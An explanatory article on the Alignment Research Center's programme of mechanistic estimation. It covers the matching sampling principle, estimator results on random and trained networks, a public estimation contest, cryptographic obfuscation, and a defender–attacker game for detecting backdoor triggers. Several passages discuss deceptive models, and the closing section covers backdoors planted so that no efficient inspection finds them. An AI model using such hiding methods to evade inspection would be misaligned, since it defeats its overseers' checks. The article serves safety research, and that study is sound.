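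In some cases ARC expects only a constant factor of this kind, so it states the principle in terms of matching sampling rather than beating it. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling would do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. But the inequality guarantees only a sampler's accuracy, so it is little help with catastrophes too rare to sample.

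The argument also assumes that every discrepancy is either structure, which π can describe briefly, or patternless detail, which G can work through at least as fast as a sampler could. Cryptography suggests a third category: structure that looks like patternless detail to anyone without the key. The MSP allows for this by letting π contain the key, though whether anyone could find the key is a separate question.

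### Explaining a network while it trains

The main version of the MSP doesn't cover how to find the advice π, which is useful only if it can be found. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", which replaces the arbitrary θ with a training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into parameters. The seed represents all the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into suitable advice within a fixed multiple of T's running time. The error bound is the same as before, except that it averages over seeds as well as contexts.

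Since E receives the seed, it can follow all of training. ARC pictures it working in parallel with T and adding to π as each training step adds structure to θ. If E took as long as T, explaining a model would double the cost of producing it, which Neyman and colleagues call a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture lets E take any fixed multiple of T's running time, and a developer willing to pay double might well refuse to pay a thousand times as much.

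The main version is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst possible θ and E the most helpful π. At the other extreme, T might return random weights. E then has no time to compute anything useful, so the advice may as well be empty. ARC calls the claim for random instances the average-case MSP. This version has the strongest support, because *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves an instance of it for simple layered networks.

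The MSP does not require G to check that its advice is true. The no-coincidence conjecture is stricter, because its verifier V must reject 99 percent of random circuits no matter what advice it receives. One of ARC's two reasons for dropping the requirement in the train-and-explain version is that the accuracy guarantee already covers whatever E produces, on average over seeds, so checking the advice would add nothing to the guarantee.

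The other reason is that some useful advice cannot be checked quickly. Suppose T tries a great many random settings of θ and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure would suggest. Nothing in the final weights explains the discrepancy, because it arose by chance and T selected for it. E had access to the search and can record in π that θ is an unusually lucky draw, but it has no short proof of this, so G has to accept the statement without checking it.

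Requiring proof would take a lot of computation. Suppose each setting of θ gives an independent random function. If θ is k bits long, there are 2ᵏ functions, and the most extreme typically has an average about √(1.4k) standard deviations from the expected value. For k = 1,000, that is 37 standard deviations. An estimator that can learn from π that the function is random, but not that it was selected for being extreme, needs about k times as long to match sampling, which is infeasible for a network with billions of parameters.

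Unverifiable advice is a drawback for safety. The guarantee holds only for advice that E produced from a true record of training, so a developer could not rely on an explanation supplied by a stranger or by the model itself. The arrangement does limit the earlier problem of cherry-picked arguments, because E is a fixed algorithm with a guarantee rather than an advocate who can choose what to mention.

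### A universal estimator

The MSP allows a different G for each architecture, but an estimator for a universal Turing machine, with suitable advice, would work for every architecture. A universal Turing machine is a program that can run any other program. If M is a universal Turing machine, then θ is the program it runs, and ARC stops every program after a million steps to keep running times bounded. The estimator would carry over to other architectures because any other network M_θ is equivalent to some program that is longer than θ by only a fixed amount.

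We get an even stronger claim if we leave θ empty and let the context c be the program. The advice cannot depend on c, so G has to estimate the average output of a random program without advice. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but the bound on the average error also limits the error on each of the others. Suppose that programs are 50 bits long and output 0 or 1. Each program is a 2⁻⁵⁰ share of the total, so its squared error is at most 2⁵⁰ times the average. With time for 2⁶⁰ runs, the average squared error is at most 2⁻⁶², so the error for every program is at most 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. This holds even if the programs read 300 random bits, which is far too many for G to try every input. G would probably have to search systematically for structure in each program and find the explanations that π would otherwise provide.

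Neyman and colleagues call this claim arguably bold. The claim is also one reason ARC is interested in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly and can carry out any computation. An estimator for random recurrent networks might already contain much of what a universal estimator needs.

### Structure as compression

So far π has been a string that helps, with no fixed format. ARC's main proposal for a format is that π should be a compressed version of θ. Call a program θ efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild θ, in time proportional to θ's length, and then run it. The proposal has two steps:

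1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible.
2. Given a compressible program θ, let π be its shortest efficient compression. G checks that π really does rebuild θ, then applies the first estimator to π.

Since π is a program that computes the same function as θ, and nobody can compress it further, the first estimator should be accurate on π. The scheme would turn any structured program into one that an estimator for random programs can handle.

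A simple argument supports the idea. Suppose an estimator fails for only one program in 2ᵏ. We can then specify any failure by its position in a list of all the failures, which takes k fewer bits than writing the program out. Every failure is therefore compressible in principle. But recovering a program from its position means generating the list, which could take exponential time, and the proposal requires compressed descriptions that can be decompressed quickly. Winer reports an encouraging pattern in ARC's work, still far from a theorem, in which estimator failures seem to involve some notion of complexity that accounts for computing time.

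Winer illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games solely by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all of AlphaZero's weights. This program compresses the weights very well, but recovering the weights from it requires repeating the entire training run. Winer suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, starting with this short, slow one and continuing with longer, faster ones.

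Winer also draws on a measure called sophistication, which counts the bits needed to describe a set in which a string is a typical member, but not the bits needed to pick the string out from the rest of the set. For example, a random string has no short description, but "it's random" is all that is important to know about it. A trained network would be a very strange sample from the set of all possible weights but perhaps a typical sample from some smaller set, which π would describe.

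Winer calls these thoughts half-baked and says ARC does not fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this kind. Winer thinks continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag. Neyman and colleagues add that even if good compressions exist, it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find them in the time training takes.

### Christiano's two bets

The two versions of the MSP correspond closely to the two bets that Christiano describes in *Returning to ARC*. One is a bet that explanations exist, which in terms of the MSP means that suitable advice exists. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely to succeed. ARC believes something stronger than the MSP, which is that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than those of the best empirical method as the computing budget grows.

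The train-and-explain version depends on the other bet, that explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena they explain. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds. The argument for it is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, now finds much more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it can find the explanations as well.

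This claim is about how the resources needed to explain a network grow compared with those needed to train it. The history of mathematics is weak evidence for it, since people took centuries to explain even some phenomena they had found by hand. If the resources needed for explanation grew even slightly faster than those needed for training, the gap could be enormous for the largest models. Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales less well than training. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

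Even if both bets succeed, there would still be work to do, such as handling real-world data. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the project is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### What an explanation should leave out

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left with almost no hope for its full plan. One of the objections Matolcsi published in 2025 concerned the limited capacity of an explanation. At the time, ARC planned to give the search for explanations a fixed share of the compute used to train the model, and to use a scoring rule that rewarded explaining whatever was most important. Matolcsi saw no way to write such a rule.

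Some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the text did so because of American politics. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will never expose a deceptive model. A rule can also demand too much explanation. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. A search that earned credit for connecting the two facts might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the mechanism behind a deception.

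Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts as regularities without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This worried Christiano, because ARC would then have no clear reason not to treat "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

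To explain everything without making the capacity problem worse, Christiano replaces the single estimator with a family, G_m, where m is the computing budget. The advice π describes only the structure the model has learned, and a network with a trillion parameters should need advice of roughly that size. A model's behavior also has endless patternless detail, like the 1,024 outputs in the earlier circuit. G_m works through more of that detail as m increases, so the detail takes up no space in π, and nobody has to decide which parts of it are important.

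The reply removes the need for a scoring rule only if the MSP is true of trained networks, because it assumes that all of a network's structure fits into advice about as long as the network itself. One π should be enough for typical questions about a model, but a specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. Questions about safety are specific, so they may need this extra advice. A few thousand bits are very few compared with a trillion parameters, but someone would still have to find the right ones.

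Christiano concedes that a version of the capacity problem remains for facts about the outside world, because ARC must still decide which of them to learn from data. ARC allows ordinary sampling for learning these facts. Winer argues that training has optimized a model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but that nature's parameters have not been optimized this way unless someone has tampered with the data. For example, if inputs come from a bell curve with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then mechanistically calculate a network's average output over that curve. The error shrinks with the number of samples at the same rate as in plain sampling, but is smaller by a constant factor.

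Christiano relies on a preference for simple facts to keep "the model behaves well" off the list of facts taken as given. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to record, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC has worked on this part less than on the rest and has no exact rule for it. Christiano grants that the new plan is much more ambitious than the old one. He expects that if the new plan fails, ARC will probably also be unable to explain networks in fully defined settings that don't involve the outside world, such as a Python interpreter.

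## How well mechanistic estimators have worked

Most of the evidence for mechanistic estimators comes from random problems that need no advice, such as untrained networks. ARC treats these problems as a base case and hopes to work out later how an estimator should change with each step of training. There are few results for trained networks, and the best methods for them so far still run the network on many inputs.

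### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

A flat boundary through the origin divides space into two half-spaces. Given several random half-spaces of this kind in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the chance that a random point x lies in all of them. This is also the chance that every neuron in a one-layer network is active at once.

Describe each half-space by a vector a of length 1, so that x lies inside when a·x ≥ 0, and let the coordinates of x be independent draws from a standard bell curve. ARC's estimator takes the half-spaces one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the function equal to 1 if x lies in every half-space so far and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version the polynomial is linear, α + β·x, and the procedure is as follows:

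1. Start with α = 1 and β = 0, since no half-space has excluded anything yet.
2. Multiply the polynomial by the function that is 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside it. This step is exact, but the result is no longer a polynomial.
3. Replace the result with the linear function closest to it in mean squared error. Its coefficients are α′ = α/2 + (a·β)/√(2π) and β′ = β/2 + αa/√(2π).
4. After the last half-space, return α, which is the average value of α + β·x.

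Suppose two half-spaces have vectors with a dot product of 0.1. If lying in one were independent of lying in the other, the chance of a random point lying in both would be 1/4. The procedure adds 0.1/(2π) to this and returns 0.26592, while the exact answer is 0.26594. Each update takes only a few times as many operations as checking whether one point lies in the half-space, so the whole estimate takes about as much computation as a handful of samples, each of which would return only a 0 or a 1.

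Step 3 loses information. With four half-spaces, for example, the linear version misses part of the combined effect of the first being correlated with the third and the second with the fourth. A quadratic polynomial would capture this effect, but would require tracking about n²/2 coefficients. To decide what to keep, ARC asks which parts of the current function are likely to affect the final answer after the remaining half-spaces are applied. Because random half-spaces have no preferred direction, the low-degree parts matter most.

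The same approach works for random 3CNF formulas, where the task is to estimate how many assignments satisfy every clause. The estimator multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each. For both half-spaces and formulas, ARC's estimators roughly match or outperform sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors. ARC has made less progress on permanents of random matrices. Matrices of random +1s and −1s are easy because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated, but matrices whose entries have a nonzero mean are harder. ARC has shared its working notes on these problems but not yet a full paper. The method also relies on symmetry, which random problems have and trained networks generally lack.

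### Wide random networks

The strongest result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function to each neuron. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of a particular MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks every cumulant up to some order K.

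Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, as the width n (the number of neurons per layer) grows. Their basic algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling in the same time, up to a constant factor. A version that stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form is faster than sampling by a factor of n, if the target mean squared error is at most about 1/n². Both theorems average over the random choice of weights and require the nonlinear function to be a polynomial, which ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general functions with more work.

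The evidence for ReLU is experimental. The experiments covered networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the compressed algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a sampler using the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with 8 the advantage disappeared once K reached 4. The error is conjectured to grow at most like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, so greater width would make up for greater depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as L grows without limit, or on a narrow network when the required error becomes very small.

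The formulas alone were not enough to get these results. The covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks like 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink, so an approximation that is accurate for different neurons fails when the same neuron appears twice in a group. Wu and colleagues calculate those cases separately and also track one extra number when K is odd. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm did worse than sampling on wide networks.

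Their comparison counts operations rather than measuring running time. In their current code, steps that account for few of the operations take most of the running time, though they expect better engineering would fix this.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 with a threshold that a neuron seldom crosses, then estimated how often the neuron crossed it. Sampling with similar compute allows 5,695 runs. For events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, the sampling estimate is typically wrong by about ten times the true probability, so an estimate of zero would be more accurate. The mechanistic estimate was off by less than 30 percent. It was more accurate than every method they compared it with until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

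### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest to improve on these methods. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to find out how much such models could contribute to its research.

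Each entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. Its score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, which counts as at least 10 percent. Lower scores are better. The networks in the warm-up round had width 256 and 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the number of layers to 32 and the total prize money to more than $150,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers and set a budget of about 2.2 trillion operations for each. In every round the budget was enough to run the network roughly 65,000 times.

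Sampling did better in Phase 1, which ended in August. AIcrowd reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, and gives this as the reason for making the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower. One entrant's *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how switching from an analytic estimator to an improved sampler made the score 23 times better.

The most successful published methods of Phase 1 chose their inputs carefully rather than at random. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input has to vary. For example, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of directions spread so evenly that averaging over them gives the exact average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes another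 entrant's theorem limiting how much such sets can be improved. In the infinite-width model of a 32-layer network, no fixed set of the same size with nonnegative weights has an error more than about 0.02 percent lower than that of the complete 66,048-direction set. These methods are deterministic, but they are not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because they treat the network's behavior on the chosen inputs as representative of its behavior on the rest.

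The table compares some public scores with that of a plain sampler. The sampling score for Phase 2 is an entrant's measurement.

| Phase | Entry | Score | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest-ranked entry, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times better |
| 1 | Team Puffi, fixed directions with an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times better |
| 1 | skye_nygaard, fixed directions | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 times better |
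| 1 | Team Puffi, fully mechanistic | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times worse |
| 2 | Leader on September 10, method unpublished | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | about 440 times better |
| 2 | 504aldo, cumulant propagation | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 220 times better |
| 2 | ARC's example, covariance propagation | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 times better |

The first row shows the best entry left after a final rescoring removed two with implausibly low errors. Nobody has publicly explained how the removed entries worked. The remaining entry's raw error is about a fifth of the error from the fixed directions, so if its score is genuine, it must do more than average over a fixed set.

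Cumulant methods worked poorly on deep networks in Phase 1. An earlier edition of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that ARC's own third-order method made the error 46 times smaller at 4 layers but only 1.3 times smaller at 32. At 32 layers, the fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Another entrant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could know. Even that estimator would have placed only about fifth, according to jamesrahenry.

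Mechanistic methods still improved during the contest. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry rebuilds an approximate fourth cumulant at each layer from a few patterns in the covariances. Its error was about half that of the full fourth-order method, using roughly 1/200 of the compute. The team also used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct the results from its fixed directions, and this correction reduced the final error by 17.6 percent.

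In a reply on the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry mapped where analytic methods become more accurate than sampling. The table gives the median error of a basic analytic estimator divided by that of a sampler with the same budget, so a number below 1 means the analytic estimator had the lower median error.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
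|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The Phase 1 networks, with width 256 and 32 layers, were almost exactly at the boundary, where a good sampler easily beats a basic analytic method. On the Phase 2 networks, the analytic method started with an eightfold advantage.

The Phase 2 results support this. In *Everything we tried*, the one-person team 504aldo published a cumulant estimator that ranked tenth of 139 on September 10. Claude wrote all the code. The estimator tracks the third cumulant and approximates part of the fourth as a multiple of the covariance. The entrants ranked above it had similar or slightly lower errors and used much less computing. They had not published their methods, and 504aldo could not work them out. These standings are provisional, because Phase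 2 ran until October 17 and the organizers rank the final entries on new networks.

So the best documented methods relied on chosen or random inputs in Phase 1 and on cumulants in Phase 2. It is unknown whether the top entry in either phase was mechanistic. Even 504aldo's estimator departs from ARC's ideal in one respect. Nobody has derived the multiple that links the fourth cumulant to the covariance, so 504aldo instead fitted it to eight public networks and assumed it would hold for others. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it is less interested in methods that depend on finely tuned constants, and it awards a separate prize for mechanistic ideas.

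### Trained networks

Some networks remain easy to analyze after training. If an MLP has one hidden ReLU layer, no biases, and independent standard normal inputs, we can calculate its average output exactly, whatever its weights. The input to each hidden neuron is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too. If the neuron's weight vector has length s, its average value after the ReLU is s/√(2π). Multiplying these averages by the output weights and adding them up gives the network's average output, and takes about as long as running the network once.

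With a second hidden layer, this calculation fails because the values entering that layer are no longer normally distributed. In a wide random network, these values are nearly normal because each is a sum of many small and weakly related terms. Training can create strong relationships among neurons, and the cumulants an estimator leaves out may then not be small.

Wu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they used their estimator to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They adjusted the weights to reduce the estimated error instead of the error on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimator may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from random ones. They also cite work from 2022 by Fischer and colleagues, who used means and covariances to train small networks to recognize handwritten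 digits. Mechanistic estimates can therefore guide training on a small scale, but neither result identifies what a trained network has learned.

The main study on language models is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. They used models with one, two or four layers, all of them transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For eight kinds of random text, including English, Spanish and computer code, they estimated how often a model would pick a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually not turn up a single case.

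"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects for having favored them. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple description to its internal activity, and calculates how often that activity would produce the token. The better extrapolation method splits the activity into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any run, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

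Importance sampling performed best. On one model size, the best importance sampler had an average loss of 2.2 (lower is better), compared with 3.8 for the best extrapolation method and 6.5 for guessing the same probability every time. On another model size, the losses were 3.2, 4.9 and 6.9. Extrapolating by presuming independence therefore helped, but searching for inputs that trigger the rare event helped more. The comparison may understate the value of extrapolation for safety, because importance sampling fails if no search can find the trigger. Extrapolation does not need the trigger, but it assumes that the activity behind the rare event resembles the activity on ordinary inputs, so it is not mechanistic either.

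A successor from July, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches over the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Methods that approach a rare event through many small changes can be applied to these numbers, but they are hard to apply to text because a word can't be changed slightly. The paper extends rare-event estimation in trained transformers through better sampling, not through deduction from the weights.

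Before asking for an explanation of a trained network, one needs to know what would count as a coincidence. ARC's conjecture uses random reversible circuits because their outputs on different inputs look unrelated. In *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson asked which random neural networks share this property. They proved that wide networks with natural settings have it exactly when the function applied to each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve.

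ReLU fails this test because its average is about 0.4. For two inputs at right angles to each other, the correlation between a very wide random ReLU network's responses is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A deep ReLU network therefore gives similar outputs for very different inputs, much like the deep circuits that ARC ruled out. Subtracting a constant from ReLU to make its average zero solves the problem, and tanh, another common function, already has an average of zero. The result offers a more natural setting for the conjecture than reversible circuits, but it does not provide a verifier or show that surprising networks have explanations.

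ARC has also tried to explain trained networks completely, starting with very small ones. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that had learned simple tasks. In one task, a recurrent network reads a list of numbers and must find the position of the second largest. ARC more or less understands a version with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, but not one with 432 parameters that reads ten. The smallest commercial language models have millions of times as many parameters. When ARC announced the contest a few months later, it still called designing good estimators for trained networks challenging, "even for tiny models".

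No mechanistic estimator has yet used advice about learned structure to gain a general advantage over sampling. Winer admits that this is a gap in ARC's understanding.

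## Program obfuscation and explanations that cannot be found

If an estimator uses advice about a trained network, someone has to find that advice. Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that anyone could always find it by studying the finished network. Cryptographers can, at least in theory, obfuscate a program, which means rewriting it so that it behaves exactly as before but reveals very little about how it works. Obfuscation is why Vaintrob doubts that heuristic arguments could uncover deliberately hidden deception.

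### What an obfuscated program hides

Ideally, someone who had the rewritten code could learn from it only what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and coauthors proved that no method achieves this for every program. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) explains that the core idea of the proof is to run a program on its own code.

Suppose a program contains two long secret strings, a password and a reply. It returns the reply to anyone who enters the password. It also accepts the code of any program, runs that code on the password, and reports whether the result is the reply. Someone who can only submit inputs has almost no chance of guessing either string, so they cannot tell this program from a decoy that never returns the reply. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program its own code as input, and only the real program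 will report a match.

Cryptographers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. iO can still hide a secret in a program if another program of the same size computes the same function without revealing the secret. The obfuscated original then does not reveal the secret either, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from the other program's obfuscation.

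iO is weak on its own. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, point out that its existence would not even imply that P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and function, which would be perfect iO. But anyone who also has a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, can use iO to build almost everything else in cryptography.

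Software companies have sold obfuscation tools for decades, and attackers have always broken them eventually. Cryptographers also broke many of the first serious iO candidates, which appeared from 2013 on. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction with a security proof from fairly well understood assumptions. There are four, and each has to hold even against attackers with considerably more than polynomial time:

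- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Nobody can recover a list of secret numbers from many linear equations when every equation is slightly off.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN).** The task is the same, but most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. With 10,000 unknowns, for example, one equation in 100 might be wrong.
- **SXDH.** In certain groups built from elliptic curves, nobody who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
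- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** It produces substantially more bits than its seed contains, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.

Nobody has proved any of these, and some have more support than others. An algorithm that solved typical instances of LWE would also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes finding a similar guarantee for LPN as a central open question. Earlier reductions applied only when nearly half the equations are wrong, while obfuscation needs errors to be rare. The paper's own reduction, for equations modulo 2, handles rarer errors but has a weaker conclusion. It turns an efficient LPN solver into two algorithms such that, for every error-correcting code, either the first decodes the code or the second detects a hidden pattern in a related code.

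A large quantum computer would break SXDH. A 2022 paper by Jain, Lin and Sahai, cited in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), dropped LWE from the list of assumptions but still needs LPN, the simple generator and a relative of SXDH. Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it.

These constructions are far too slow to use. Buterin (2026) estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer method, diamond iO, is much faster but still impractical, and it relies on assumptions that few people have tested.

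### Short advice for a disguised circuit

Obfuscation does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture. As with other efficient ways of generating circuits, a record of how the circuit was generated can serve as the advice. For an obfuscated version of a reversible circuit C, that record consists of C, a proof that C has property P, the obfuscator's random choices, and a proof that the obfuscator never changes what a circuit computes.

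Without the record of random choices, C might not be enough. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved that deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same function is as hard as any problem in coNP. So unless NP equals coNP, some equivalent pairs have no short proof of equivalence. The matching sampling principle (MSP) doesn't require such a proof, so the advice for an obfuscated program could be the original program.

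Canetti and colleagues want to obfuscate reversible circuits, the kind of circuit ARC's conjecture is about, by local mixing. Local mixing repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that compute the same thing. The log of replacements is a short proof that the circuit's function has not changed, since a replacement involving six wires can be checked with only 64 test inputs.

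If a log of reasonable length connected every pair of equivalent circuits of the same size, Jordan's result would imply that NP equals coNP. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues, 2023) concludes that equivalent circuits probably fall into separate regions that local replacements cannot connect. If so, mixing can reach only some of the circuits equivalent to the original, and it is secure only if nobody can tell the regions apart.

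Canetti and colleagues start with a tool that only has to obfuscate random circuits of limited length, and use it to obfuscate any reversible circuit:

1. Obfuscate a random circuit twice, and join one copy to the reverse of the other. The combined circuit leaves every input unchanged, but this is hard to see.
2. To disguise a single gate, generate circuits of this kind until one begins with that gate, then remove the gate. Every gate they use undoes itself, so what remains computes the same function as the gate.
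3. Join the disguised gates in order, obfuscating the circuit again around each seam.

The security proof relies on the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, which ARC also uses to calculate how rare P is. The proof also needs a new assumption about splitting a circuit in two. Suppose we insert a random circuit between the halves, followed by its reverse. We then replace the first half and the random circuit with one long random circuit that computes the same function, and do the same with the reverse and the second half. The assumption is that nobody can tell the joined result from a long random circuit that computes the same function as the original circuit. Canetti and colleagues warn that there may be no efficient way to refute this assumption even if it is false, because nobody knows how to sample the circuits it concerns.

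Canetti and colleagues have only heuristic candidates for the tool itself. Simple replacements are easy to undo. For example, most pairs of gates in a wide circuit can be swapped without changing what the circuit computes, so an attacker can cancel much of the shuffling by putting the gates into a standard order. The proposed method first adds redundant gates to the circuit, then spreads the redundancy over larger and larger groups of gates. They call their analysis far from rigorous.

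*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) calls local mixing a "wild and risky bet" and compares it to the design of hash functions, which took decades of attacks and repairs to become reliable. Mixing alone leaks information, so the current version adds several steps to prepare the circuit first. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) adapts the approach to quantum circuits but leaves the design of a secure replacement method to future work.

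If a method like this worked well enough, advice for ARC's conjecture could exist without anyone being able to find it. In a circuit that scrambles its input like a random permutation, about 2ⁿ inputs violate P. A designer could reroute them so that the circuit has P. Someone testing only inputs that end in n zeros would hit a rerouted one about once in 2ⁿ tries, which for n = 100 is about once in 10³⁰. If the designer also disguises the gates so that the whole circuit looks random, the designer's record of how it was built is still valid advice. But if an efficient algorithm could find advice from the finished circuit, running that algorithm and then V would accept all the disguised circuits and at most 1 percent of random ones. This would distinguish the two, which the disguise is supposed to prevent.

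Ordinary iO is not enough for this argument. An obfuscated program may have a recognizable format that few random circuits share, in which case V can accept it by checking for that format. Local mixing comes closer because it is meant to make circuits look random, but its assumptions do not establish this for entire circuits. They also cover a smaller set of gates than ARC's conjecture.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

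A result about backdoors shows more directly what obfuscation prevents. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger and normally almost everywhere else. A deceptive model is similar, with evidence that training is over as its trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the finished model will detect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore gave the defender an easier task, which is to recognize the trigger when it arrives. They studied the following game, for a given class of functions that output 0 or 1:

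1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

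Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that nearly always agree and pick an input where they differ, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise they could start with a function that already had a backdoor at the trigger and remove it.

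A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a neural network, it is roughly the number of parameters.

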